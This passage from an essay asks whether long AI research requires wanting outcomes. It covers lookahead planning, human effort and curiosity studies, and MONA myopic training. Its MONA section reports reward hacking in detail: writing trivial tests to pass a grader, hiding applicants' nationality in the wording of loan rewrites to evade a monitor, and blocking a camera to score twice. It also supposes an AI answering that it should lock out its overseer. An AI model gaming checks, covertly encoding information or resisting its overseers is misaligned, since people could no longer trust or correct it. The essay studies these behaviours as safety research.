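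The worlds in these proofs were built only to defeat the chooser, so Wang and colleagues also ran experiments. They used questions about a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which people, places and things are points and their relations are links. To answer a question, the system starts at one point and follows links to the answer. Questions in the WebQSP dataset mostly need one or two links, and those in CWQ typically need two to four. Each question came with a portion of the graph that contained a valid path. The researchers kept the language model and the surrounding software the same and changed only the rule for picking the next link. Lookahead followed each link two steps ahead. Their own method, FLARE, simulated 16 paths of up to three steps, scored whole paths and used those scores to rate the first links. It then took one step and planned again.

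The table gives the percentage of questions that the smallest model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, answered correctly in two existing software frameworks.

| Rule for the next link | CWQ, Think-on-Graph | WebQSP, Think-on-Graph | CWQ, Plan-on-Graph | WebQSP, Plan-on-Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-wise choice | 46.9 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 79.8 |
| Beam search | 51.3 | 77.1 | 66.7 | 82.5 |
| Lookahead | 52.7 | 77.9 | 71.7 | 84.5 |
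| FLARE | 58.1 | 85.6 | 73.9 | 90.7 |

Foresight helps in every column of the results, but the difference between beam search and lookahead is much sharper in the proofs than in the results. In the first framework, lookahead beats beam search by 1.4 points on CWQ and 0.8 on WebQSP, but does slightly worse on a third dataset, GrailQA, at 74.6% against 75.4%.

Wang and colleagues also looked at where the paths went wrong. On CWQ, step-wise choice left the best path after 1.6 steps on average and then reached the answer only 5.2% of the time. With lookahead, the first error came after 2.8 steps, and recovery rose to 21.4%. The researchers also marked certain first steps as traps. Step-wise choice took the trap 56.3% of the time on CWQ, beam search 72.4% and lookahead 24.7%. These trap rates deserve some caution, because a trap was by definition a step that scored well locally and led somewhere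 worse, so rules that follow the local score were almost bound to take it. Beam search also fell into traps more often than step-wise choice but answered more questions, so the first step cannot fully explain the results. The researchers got better evidence by controlling the first step. When they forced a correct one, the rules performed equally well, and when they forced a trap, all of them failed.

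The paper acknowledges the limits of its setting. The graph never changes, each link leads to one known place, and a score is available while the system plans. The paper does not study chance events, hidden information or environments that the system must learn about as it goes. These gaps matter for the proof search, because nobody has a map of which lemmas lead where. Simulating the proof of a lemma accurately would more or less require proving it, so lookahead there depends on a forecast that may be wrong. FLARE also runs a fixed number of simulations for each decision, so it never evaluates whether another one would be worth the extra computation, which is the question metareasoning addresses.

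I also doubt the paper's picture of language models, or at least its generality. It assumes that a model's reasoning amounts to step-wise choice, but a chain of thought can include sentences that weigh what a step will lead to. The knowledge-graph tests used models from 2024, so the results show little about systems that now reason for hours.

### Giving the step-wise chooser better numbers

A small example shows what the three propositions leave open. A thinker must choose between two first steps. The first gives a reward of 5 and leads to no further reward. The second gives 3 and leads to a further 10. A thinker that considers only immediate reward compares 5 with 3, takes the first step and ends with 5. A thinker that looks ahead compares 5 + 0 with 3 + 10, takes the second step and ends with 13.

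Now give the first thinker a card with a number for each step, 5 for the first and 13 for the second. It still compares two numbers and takes the larger, with no simulation and no thought for what comes next, and it ends with 13. The card does the job of a value function, and each number on it is the full value of the step:

full value of a step = reward now + full value of the best step after it

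If the card's numbers are correct at every point in a task, always choosing the option with the highest number produces the best path, however long the task is, because each number already includes the value of the best continuation. Reinforcement learning has long relied on this, and it holds for thinking too. In the example with two lemmas, the one-step rule failed because it gave the first check a value of −2. A chooser using 9.5 instead would have gone ahead with the check.

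The first proposition of Wang and colleagues does not conflict with this. Their proof starts from a fixed score and then constructs a world where choosing by that score fails, and they say they do not assume the score reflects long-run reward. In that world, the step-wise chooser would go straight to the prize if *a* scored 0 and *b* scored the size of the reward. After simulating, FLARE also chooses this way, picking whichever first step has the highest number.

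The numbers do not have to be accurate, since only their order matters. A card that read 1 and 2 would have worked as well as one that read 5 and 13. So a crude rule, such as continuing wherever the last hour produced a verified lemma, can work as long as it usually ranks the better step first in the situations the system meets.

The theory supports only a modest version of premise 3, that good control needs a signal that carries information about results. A chooser whose scores have no connection with where its steps lead can succeed only by luck. But the theory does not settle where the signal must come from. A search can compute it on the spot, as FLARE does, which fits the definition of an outcome-seeking drive fairly well. Training can also build it into a model beforehand. In tests on text-based household tasks, Wang and colleagues report success rates of 77.8% for FLARE, 77.4% for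 a model that had learned by reinforcement and reasoned before acting, and 61.3% for a plain step-by-step agent. A person can also supply the signal by grading each step with the rest of the project in mind, which is the idea behind training on per-step approval. The person then does the looking ahead, and the chooser may not know why one step got a higher mark than another.

The theory also doesn't determine how far into the future the concern extends, because the rewards and the stopping point are inputs to the calculation. Suppose the first step also led to a payment of 20 one year after the task ended. A card that counted only the task would still show 5 and 13, while one that also counted the following year would show 25 and 13. The same chooser would then switch without any change in how it chooses. If a proof search's values stop at hour 40, the theory gives it no reason to prefer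 one state of the world to another at hour 41.

However, the cost of thinking can give a thinker reason to act on the world outside itself. In the first example, a faster machine that cut the cost of checking B from 5 to 1 would be worth 4 to the thinker, so an ideal thinker that could buy the machine would pay up to 4 for it. The theory's basic form leaves this out, because in it computations have no effects outside the thinker. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same weighing of benefit against cost to agents that operate graphical interfaces. It points out that such an agent may have to act on its environment to observe it, and that a single tool may both return information and carry out actions. When such an agent chooses its next step of thinking, it is sometimes also choosing what to do in the world.

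## Do people need motivation to keep thinking?

An ideal thinker that doesn't care how things turn out will not think if thinking has any downside. People, though not ideal thinkers, are the main example of minds that keep research going for years. Psychologists have measured some of what keeps them at it.

### What effort is worth

Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, proposed that the brain treats hard thinking as an investment. They illustrated this with the Stroop task, in which people see the name of a colour printed in a different colour, such as GREEN in red ink, and have to name the ink colour. Without instructions, people read the word. Reading is automatic, but naming the ink takes control because a goal has to override a strong habit.

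In their theory, each possible use of control has an identity, meaning what you set yourself to do, and an intensity, meaning how hard you try. Its expected value is:

EVC = Σ (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome) − cost of control

The brain compares the options and chooses the one with the highest value. Here are some invented figures, in cents, for one Stroop trial.

| Effort | Chance of a right answer | Cost of control | Value if a right answer pays 10 | Value if it pays 30 |
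|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| Medium | 85% | 2 | 6.5 | 23.5 |
| High | 95% | 4 | 5.5 | 24.5 |

If each right answer earns 10 cents, medium effort is best, and at 30 cents, trying hard is worthwhile. If right answers earn nothing, no level of effort is worthwhile, and the person does best to rely on habit.

The value of an outcome also includes the value of what the person can do next, multiplied by a discount between 0 and 1. Suppose a mathematician is stuck on a lemma. Another hour of work brings no reward in itself and takes effort valued at −2, but it has a 50% chance of leading to a position worth 10. With a discount of 0.9, the hour is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 2.5, so she carries on. With a discount of 0.3, it is worth −0.5, so she gives up, even though she is just as good at mathematics.

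The formula resembles the one for the value of a computation, except that it subtracts an amount for control itself as well as for time. Shenhav and colleagues cite experiments in which people put off a goal, or accepted a smaller reward, to avoid a task that needed control.

Other experiments fit the theory's main predictions. Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, found that people exerted more cognitive control when good performance paid more, and also when their pay depended more on their performance. People also tend to speed up when good answers earn a reward and to slow down and take care when bad ones bring a penalty, according to *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment*. Kool and Botvinick (2014) summarise earlier work as showing that people exert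 control robustly only when they have an incentive.

Shenhav and colleagues also claimed that a single brain region, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, does the calculation. That claim remains in dispute. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex*, Vriens, Vassena and colleagues (2025) describe a field with no consensus about what the region does. The findings about pay and effort don't depend on where in the brain the calculation happens.

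These results support premise 3 as a description of people, since the control people exert responds to the outcomes they expect. The results are weaker evidence that thinking needs motivation at all. Experimenters raise or lower the reward and see effort rise or fall, but they don't test anyone who wants nothing.

### Dopamine and the price of a hard task

A more direct test is to use a drug to change how much people want to think while keeping the pay the same. Dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain, and the striatum, a region deep in the brain, depends heavily on it. *Dopamine Promotes Cognitive Effort by Biasing the Benefits Versus Costs* (Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2020) studied 50 adults aged 18 to 43. Participants did a memory task called the N-back, in which they watched items appear one at a time and reported whether each matched the one N places earlier, so a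 higher N made the task harder. They then chose between offers, such as more money for a harder version or less money for an easier one.

Choices like these show how much money people would give up to avoid extra effort. Suppose someone finds €2 for the hard version and €1.20 for the easy one equally attractive. That person would give up as much as 80 cents to avoid the extra effort.

Westbrook and colleagues also measured how much dopamine each person's striatum could make, and tested people on methylphenidate (Ritalin), a stimulant that raises dopamine levels, and on sulpiride, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor. They found that people who could make more dopamine were more willing to do the harder work, and that both drugs increased willingness more in people who made less. A common explanation for sulpiride's effect is that it also blocks receptors that normally hold back dopamine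 release. The researchers concluded that methylphenidate works by changing how people weigh the benefits of mental work against the effort it takes.

In a companion study, *Methylphenidate boosts choices of mental labor over leisure*, 50 people chose between a mental task and free time, and they chose the task more often on methylphenidate. This choice more closely resembles the one a researcher faces daily, because the alternative to working on a hard problem is often to do very little.

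It is hard to separate willingness from ability in this research. *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* reports a double-blind study of 100 people in which methylphenidate improved learning and made people less sensitive to effort, while sulpiride made them less accurate. So if someone on methylphenidate thinks for longer, the drug may have made the thinking seem more worthwhile, made it go better, or both. The evidence linking dopamine to effort is also clearer for physical effort than for mental effort, according to *Catecholaminergic modulation of the cost of cognitive control in healthy older adults*. It describes patients with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine cells. Without their medication, they gave up rewards to avoid squeezing a handgrip, but with it they chose the hard squeeze as often as healthy people.

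These tasks are also short, and the experimenter sets them and pays people to do them. Hillman and Bilkey (2013) criticised a rival theory of effort for leaving unclear how animals persist with tiring tasks over a long time. Experiments that last minutes leave much the same gap. A mathematician who spends six years on a conjecture isn't paid per trial and has to keep deciding that the problem is worth more time.

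### Patients whose thinking does not start itself

Brain damage gives a more extreme test. In 1984 the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described three patients who had toxic damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures that includes the striatum. Patients with this condition did little when left alone, and they reported that their minds were empty. They performed much better when prompted, and their intellectual abilities seemed largely intact. Laplane called the condition a loss of psychic self-activation.

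These cases can be read as supporting the argument that long research requires wanting. The patients still had knowledge, memory and the ability to reason, but they didn't use them for any project of their own. If ability were enough to keep a person thinking, an intelligent patient alone in a room would presumably find something to think about. Other conditions also fit this reading. *Computational Models of Anterior Cingulate Cortex* cites work linking damage to the anterior cingulate cortex with apathy in people, and with poor choices between effort and reward in animals.

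On another reading, the cases show that people can have the ability to reason without the drive to do it. If a doctor's question is enough to make a patient reason well, the drive can come from someone else. A persistent enough companion might prompt a patient through a fairly long piece of work, much as software can prompt a model.

On one reading, the prompt replaces the missing drive, so the patient reasons but only the doctor wants an answer. On the other, it rouses a drive that still works but can't start by itself, so the patient does want to answer for a few minutes. The patients' behaviour is the same either way. A test question also tells the patient what to think about and what would count as an answer. Success on such questions therefore shows little about whether a patient could choose the next question, which is most of what the forty-hour proof search demands.

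Three patients is also a very small sample, and damage of this kind rarely affects only one function. The cases make it plausible that self-started thought in people depends on a mechanism separate from reasoning. They can't show how long prompted thought would last, because the patients were given short tests rather than research to do.

### How much of thinking do we do?

According to premise 2 of the argument, something must repeatedly choose among possible next thoughts. The philosopher Galen Strawson questions whether people do much of this choosing. In his 2003 essay "Mental Ballistics", he argues that most thinking happens to us. You can set your mind to a problem, and bring it back when it wanders, but the ideas then either come or don't. You can't choose a particular thought before you have it, because to choose it you would already have to be thinking it.

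Many mathematicians would recognise this description. If it is right, people control their thinking mostly by making a few decisions, such as which problem to take up, whether to return to it and whether to trust an idea that has just occurred to them. This would make the patients with empty minds somewhat easier to understand, since they may mainly not be taking the small step of setting their minds to something.

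Strawson's view weakens the argument less than it first appears to. In the thinking loop, the proposer can produce ideas without anyone choosing them, and wanting matters afterwards, when the critic keeps one idea and drops another. Which ideas arrive also depends on the question being worked on. Someone who has spent a week on a lemma has thoughts about it in the shower that people who have never heard of it don't. Strawson's view does threaten the idea that a mind weighs the expected result of every thought before having it.

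The philosopher Jane Friedman treats inquiry as an activity aimed at settling a question. On this account, someone who inquires whether a conjecture is true wants the question settled, and a disproof would settle it as well as a proof. Someone who wants the conjecture to be true has a different aim, and may search less hard for a counterexample. The aim Friedman describes matches the narrowest desire in the proof search, which is only to know whether the conjecture holds.

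### Do curious people want knowledge?

Curiosity looks like the clearest case of wanting to know something for its own sake. Nagel (2023) argues in *Natural curiosity* that curiosity is an intrinsic desire for knowledge.

She describes an experiment in which people waited four minutes in a room with a box of trick pens. Clicking a pen with a red sticker always gave a mild electric shock, and clicking one with a green sticker never did. Pens with yellow stickers might or might not give a shock. On average, people clicked 4.16 yellow pens, 1.69 green ones and 1.03 red ones. The only use of clicking a pen was to find out what would happen.

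In another experiment, people gave up money to learn a lottery result early, even though knowing it could not change the result. Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, ran a lottery in which each round paid 20 cents or nothing, with even odds. During an 18-second wait, participants watched five cards turn over one at a time. They could choose cards that revealed the result early, for 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents taken from any winnings, or cards that revealed nothing. The 40 people in the first experiment chose the informative cards in 44% of rounds and gave up 2.9% of the available winnings. Another 40 people did nearly the same in a second experiment.

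Bennett and colleagues think this happens because people dislike staying uncertain, rather than because they desire knowledge. In the first experiment, a model that penalized each stretch of uncertainty fitted 37 of the 40 people better than a model that valued only money. On this account, information is attractive because it relieves an unpleasant state.

The same difficulty arises in animal studies. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which monkeys, rats, mice, pigeons and starlings choose to learn early whether a reward is coming, though they can't influence it. Pigeons and starlings do so even when the informative option gives a fifth as much food. But the birds may simply like the signal that food is coming. Pigeons, at least, don't seem to seek out signals that bring only bad news, which they would do if they wanted to know. Goldfish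 showed no preference for learning early.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that a creature can't want something it has no concept of, and that a bee has no concept of knowledge. In his view, a lost bee is curious about where the hive is, but it doesn't represent a change in its own mind. He has since added that simple internal signals, with contents like "not known" and "learning is happening", start and reward the search.

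Nagel replies by comparing curiosity to thirst. Neurons detect the concentration of ions, but thirst functions to keep the whole body's fluids in balance. Similarly, she argues, the brain detects surprise, but curiosity aims at knowledge, because creatures like us learn when events violate our expectations. She thinks Carruthers's account has trouble with curiosity about familiar things. For example, your curiosity about a sealed envelope you have promised not to open grows, even though the envelope looks the same on the third day. Carruthers also sometimes allows any belief that answers the question, even a false one, to satisfy curiosity.

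Both explain curiosity by an internal signal, which matters more for the argument about long research than which of them is right. In Nagel's account, surprise can occasionally occur without a gain in knowledge, as when an illusion surprises you and leaves you with a false belief. A critic that counts verified lemmas carries the same risk. A researcher driven by surprise could spend years on oddities, and one driven by relief from uncertainty could stop at the first answer that felt settled.

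### Curiosity without caring about it

Soares, who argued that long tasks and wanting go together, does not think they require human curiosity. In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, he distinguishes curiosity as something we value for its own sake, as a drive that evolution gave us, and as a set of useful behaviours, such as noticing a surprise and studying it until it makes sense. He argues that a capable AI will probably need the behaviours, but that this doesn't mean it will value curiosity or have the drive.

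Calculation could produce the same behaviours. Suppose a computer check in the forty-hour search gives a result that no route predicted. A curious mathematician looks into it because it bothers her. A system without curiosity could look into it because it estimates that finding an explanation would take an hour and have a 10% chance of settling the conjecture, and that its other options are worse. It would stop once an explanation was no longer useful, whereas she might keep working on it all night.

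This removes the need to have curiosity as an end, but not the need for some other end. Soares himself thinks it is hard to achieve goals without trying to, in some general sense.

A reader who replied to the post asked how a mind would become clever enough to arrive at curious behaviour by calculation. On this view, a curiosity drive is an effective way to train a mind because it adds rewards where the world offers few. Experiments on game-playing programs partly support this. Nagel points out that AlphaZero mastered chess without curiosity. Its reward depended only on whether it won or lost, and a game lasts about 40 moves a side. Its successor MuZero failed at *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which random play reaches the first reward about once in 500,000 attempts. MuZero scored no points after a million rounds of training, while an average person scores about 4,700. Programs that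 earn reward for surprise do well at the game.

Research looks more like the labyrinth than like chess, because its rewards come late and rarely. But MuZero had to learn everything by trial and error, and Gwern argues that many AI systems won't have to. In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, a reply to Soares, he explains curiosity as a response to limits that animals face. Each animal starts learning almost from scratch, has only one life in which to make its learning worthwhile, and can't copy what another brain knows. AI systems can learn from records of what people have already tried, including their mistakes, and copies of one system can pool their experience.

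### What carries over to machines

All the evidence about people comes from one kind of brain, so we can't use it to separate what long thinking requires from what only human brains require. For some findings the difference is probably large. People dislike mental effort, and motivation helps them overcome that dislike. A language model needs no such help to write its next token, because the software around it runs it again. So the cost of control in the theory of Shenhav and colleagues has no obvious counterpart in such a model, and neither does the difficulty of getting started each morning. Laplane's patients may be a poor guide for the same reason, since they had lost a way of getting started.

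Motivation also directs thinking, and this role seems more likely to carry over to machines. Even a system that never gets tired has to choose among the three routes of the proof search, and the human evidence suggests no way to choose well without ranking them by their likely results. But that evidence doesn't show that a machine's ranking must come from something like a human drive, and the cases of the prompted patients suggest that even in people, someone else can provide some of the direction.

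A language model learns from text by people who were curious, stubborn or afraid of being wrong, and it may reproduce how they worked. If it writes that a result is puzzling and goes back to check it, the check is useful whether or not anything in the model resembles the feeling that led people to write such sentences. So if a model's research habits resemble a person's, that is weak evidence that they have the same cause.

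Gwern's proposal for exploring without curiosity shows how different a machine's design could be from ours. Each copy of a system would commit to one hypothesis and follow it until it succeeded or failed, and a shared model would then learn from all the attempts. In a proof search, one copy might spend all 40 hours on the direct route without considering whether to stop. No copy would be curious, and only the shared model would compare routes, after the copies had finished.

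## Can each step of thought be chosen without looking ahead?

A thinker could choose each step of long research without looking ahead by always taking the option with the highest score, as long as the scores already reflect what each step leads to. It could leave concern for the final result to whoever sets the scores. AI researchers call this myopic, or short-sighted, control. It suggests a reply to the argument that long research requires wanting outcomes. This reply keeps premise 3, that good choices must respond to expected results, but puts most of that response outside the thinker.

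### Unable to look ahead, or not rewarded for it

A system can be short-sighted because it cannot forecast. At hour 12 of the proof search, it could not tell whether a weaker lemma might help finish the proof, so it would be of little use. A system that forecasts well can also be short-sighted, if its training never rewarded a step for what came later. It may predict that the weaker lemma would lead to a proof by hour 17, and use the prediction only to guess how a supervisor would mark the suggestion.

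Serious proposals for myopic control concern systems that can forecast. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA*, Byrnes compares such a system to an employee who believes, whenever she writes an email, that the world will end just before she presses Send, and that her boss will then judge the email as it stands. The world doesn't end, and she believes the same about the next email. She cares about an email's effects only because her boss may have predicted them. Byrnes stresses how odd this is, since even a lazy employee knows she will see her boss next week.

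Short-sighted training encourages short-sighted behaviour but does not guarantee it. Language models first learn to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs, partly because they learned from text by people who planned ahead.

### Marking the steps instead of the answer

Suppose a model writes a ten-step solution to a maths problem, and mistakes at steps 3 and 7 cancel out. Outcome supervision grades only the final answer, which is right, so it rewards all ten steps. Process supervision grades each step, so steps 3 and 7 lose marks.

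Uesato and colleagues compared marking a model's steps with marking its results on maths word problems in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues studied step-by-step marking further in 2023. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that marking steps gave better performance and trains a model to reason in ways people endorse. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* says the method suits work where nobody has outcomes to train on, such as long-range forecasting and theoretical research.

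Marking each step does not by itself make a system short-sighted, because ordinary reinforcement learning adds the marks up. Suppose a sound second step earns 0.9 and the later steps then earn 5 in total, while a vague second step earns 0.6 but makes the later steps easier, so that they earn 6. The vague step leads to the higher total, 6.6 against 5.9, so the system learns to be vague. To prevent this, the trainers also have to stop later marks from counting toward earlier steps.

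### MONA's rule

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method from Google DeepMind that does this. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two training rules score an action as follows:

ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + approval now

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much a step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model, but must judge the step before seeing what it leads to. In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call this "foresight-via-reward". They contrast it with "foresight-via-optimization", where the model learns through training which early steps help later.

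At hour 12, no option earns any reward, because none finishes the proof. If the overseer scores the three suggestions from the thinking loop as the critic did, the lemma with an added assumption gets the highest score, and MONA makes that choice more likely in future. If the lemma turns out to be false at hour 15, the score for the hour 12 choice doesn't change, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would count the failure against that choice.

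The paper proves that when a MONA agent takes an action, it has an incentive to influence only the current state, reward and approval. An ordinary agent also has an incentive to influence every later state and reward. The proof consists of tracing arrows through a diagram of what affects what. A MONA agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of the current step.

Two further results assume perfect optimisation. If approval equals the true value of continuing in the best possible way, MONA finds the best behaviour. If it equals the value of continuing as a particular expert would, the agent does at least as well as that expert, whose next step it can always copy, and may do better.

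### Three chances to cheat

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues worried most about hacks that need several steps, because an early step can weaken the check on a later one. In each of the three test environments they built, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning counted later rewards toward earlier steps.

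In the first environment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model marked the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code earned marks according to the share of the model's own tests it passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and code that just returned that answer. It earned high marks but did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model earned lower marks but did better on the held-back tests.

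Filan (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, asked David Lindner, one of the paper's main researchers, why MONA wouldn't also learn to write trivial tests, since they are perfectly correct. Lindner thought the marking model probably favoured thorough tests a little, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He also thought the model being trained had no initial inclination toward trivial tests. The team had not tried marking for correctness alone. So the result depends partly on the overseer preferring thorough tests. But the overseer only had to rate the cheat's first step slightly lower than the alternatives, which it could do without recognising the cheat.

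In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based on the rewritten text alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced near-perfect decisions, and the monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged any. The model had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its rewrites. One applicant earned $355 a year more than she spent. When she was Welsh, which meant "accept", the rewrite described her debts as very low for her income. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the rewrite said she had very little left to spend. MONA's decisions were right about 70% of the time, and changing the nationality did not affect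 them.

The third environment was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earned 1 point, and each move subtracted 0.01. The camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera with one box could score twice. Agents with a long planning horizon learned to block the camera, and the MONA agent did not. *MONA three month later*, an update from the same team, adds that MONA training also removed this behavior from an agent that had already learned it.

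MONA did not prevent cheating within a single step. Sometimes the programming model wrote code that listed every test and its expected answer, and the researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long code. MONA also failed when approval depended on outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish each case and used its result as the approval. The agent soon learned to hint at nationality in ways that the frozen copy picked up.

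### What followed, and what it costs

The MONA team has largely moved on to other work. One of the few follow-ups is *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent researcher's study of the grid. Using the original team's released data, Heath confirmed that ordinary reinforcement learning ended with 91.5% reward hacking and MONA with none. Heath then replaced the perfect approval signal with simple classifiers trained to predict good behaviour and cheating.

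| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence either way. Heath trained those agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The approval signal may have been too poor for the agents to learn the task.

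Even with good approval from the overseer, MONA should earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, because it does not optimize total reward. The standard example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later thought it was brilliant. An overseer judging the move in advance would have rated it poorly, so Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have great difficulty learning to play it.

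For this reason they advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose cheating people could still mostly detect and correct. The problem has since become more pressing. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), modern AI agents often cheat, for instance by writing code that only satisfies the automated tests. But MONA would not prevent this kind of cheating, because a system can do it in a single step.

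### Asking again at every step

Soares's critics gave a similar reply that involves no special training. They suggested asking a question-answering system afresh after each event. Each answer would cover only one step, so the system might never care about hour 40.

Soares's defenders reply that producing the series of answers is a way of pursuing the aim. If you ask a chess program for a move each turn and play whatever it suggests, the program is playing the game, even if you call it an adviser. This seems right about the arrangement as a whole, since the person and the system together would recover from setbacks and so, in the behavioural sense, want the conjecture settled.

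The system need not want this on its own. If the person is going to switch to a different conjecture at hour 20, a system that cares only about its current answer gains nothing at hour 19 by preventing the switch. Its answers could still be dangerous. If the question is literally which action gives the best chance of settling the first conjecture by hour 40, the most accurate answer at hour 19 might be to lock the person out. A system could give that answer without wanting anything, and anyone who carried it out would get the behaviour that Soares fears.

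Asking one step at a time therefore provides little protection if the only standard is accuracy about the outcome. MONA instead relies on an overseer's judgment of each proposal, and an overseer who saw a proposal to lock people out would presumably mark it down. The critics moved toward this version. They imagined training an AI for six-month projects by having a person rate each hour of work for how well it seemed to serve the project. These ratings would often favor something other than the best route to the goal. The critics thought most of these differences would make the system safer, because it would be more likely to learn to please the rater than to want the six-month result.

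The critics also compared this to a company, which can pursue a plan for years even if not every employee cares about it. Defenders answered that companies work because employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs. The critics accepted this but said that none of those wants has to be long-term. That largely settles the disagreement about myopic control. The parts of such an arrangement probably do want things, but those wants may be short-term, such as getting a good mark for the next hour.

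### Sound in principle, doubtful in practice

Byrnes described almost the same scheme before the MONA paper. He got it from Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, and one of MONA's researchers has confirmed that the idea is the same. In this version, the AI thinks in a sealed environment and then proposes one step in the outside world. A person sometimes audits the proposal before anyone carries it out. Training changes only how the AI thinks between proposals. That thinking might last five hours, and nobody has to be able to read it.

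In his review of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Byrnes calls the idea "sound in principle". He agrees that it stops training from rewarding small, unnoticed grabs for power, which can lead the system to make large ones, but he doubts that it solves much else.

One doubt is that long-term wants may come back. Over five hours of thinking, training rewards whatever leads to a better proposal, including setting subgoals, planning ahead, noticing one's own confusion and predicting the auditor. The auditor's marks depend on expected consequences, so the system's own forecasts will tend to match them, and Byrnes expects the system to start wanting some of the consequences it forecasts. Such a want would help it earn good marks, so training would strengthen the want until the system met a situation where acting on it no longer earned them. Farquhar, Lindner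 and Shah also say there is no guarantee against long-term wants. An agent might reason about its goals and choose a single step that commits its later selves to them.

Byrnes is more confident in his other doubt, that a system trained this way may achieve very little. He imagines an AI designing an aeroplane that proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. The proposal may be excellent, but an auditor who has not followed the project cannot tell. Because the AI cares only about the mark, it has no other reason to prefer this proposal to perhaps a million similar ones, and the auditor would have to pick out the useful one.

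Proposals to gather information are even harder to judge. The AI might ask to spend $225 on a laser safety standard and say it is unsure about a rule that it already knows. An auditor who cannot see inside the AI can only reward such requests for sounding useful.

Byrnes based these doubts on AI that learns somewhat like a brain, and warned that they may not apply to language models. The MONA researchers are more hopeful about ordinary tasks. If the task is to book a table at a restaurant, an overseer might wrongly approve a click on the menu, but the overseer can see the history and will approve going back. So the agent would be somewhat inefficient but not useless.

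### An overseer for the forty-hour proof

Original research is the hardest case for this reply, because an overseer who cannot tell which half-formed idea is promising has nothing useful to teach. How much this limitation matters depends on the kind of mistake the overseer makes.

Suppose the proof needs eight useful hours of work, and each hour the system chooses among 20 proposals, one of which would help. If approval has taught it to choose the helpful one a quarter of the time, 40 hours will contain ten useful hours on average, compared with two if it chose at random. So an overseer who is usually wrong may still be good enough, provided that a bad choice loses only that hour. Real searches, such as the one by Pharos, waste a great deal.

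A consistent blind spot does far more damage. Suppose the conjecture can be settled only by the translation route, and every overseer thinks that branch of mathematics is irrelevant. A system trained on their approval will tend to avoid the route at hour 4 and at hour 30, and another 40 hours won't help. Move 37 is this kind of case, and some of the most original mathematics probably is too.

Overseers do not have to judge the conjecture itself, however, because they give most of their ratings during training, on other problems, and the system then applies what it has learned. A comment below the MONA post suggests giving human raters a problem, its intended solution, a partly finished line of reasoning and two possible next steps. The solution helps raters judge half-formed ideas that would otherwise baffle them. But they will probably favour steps toward the known proof, and a new conjecture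 may be open because the familiar kinds of step have failed. The comment also recommends marking down leaps that raters can't follow, even correct ones, which would make the system safer but also teach it to avoid some useful steps.

Choices about checking have a different problem. At hour 12, the system might propose spending two hours computing small cases. An overseer who sees only the proposal cannot tell whether the result could change what the system concludes. A written record of the system's reasoning would help if it were honest.

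The conjecture is also a case where short-sighted training may have less to offer. Farquhar and colleagues note that Move 37 turned out well because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. A formal proof comes close to this because a machine can check every line, so training on results leaves fewer ways to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is most valuable where people can't measure results well. That includes much research, such as work that aims for a better theory rather than a proof of a stated claim.

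Lengthening the step can help the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately. After five hours, the system could submit a partial proof, which is much easier to mark than a hunch. But during those five hours it has to steer itself, as in the thinking loop, dropping lemmas that stall and choosing new ones to reach the partial proof. Five-minute steps leave the system less to steer, but the overseer then has to mark hunches.

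## Can people or software supply the direction instead?

An overseer who marks each step still lets the system decide what to propose. In another reply to the argument, a person or an ordinary program chooses the next question, and the model only answers it. Premise 2 allows for this, since the "something" that chooses among possible next thoughts can be outside the model. Laplane's prompted patients took only short tests, so their cases don't show how far external direction can go.

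### Research by bounded services

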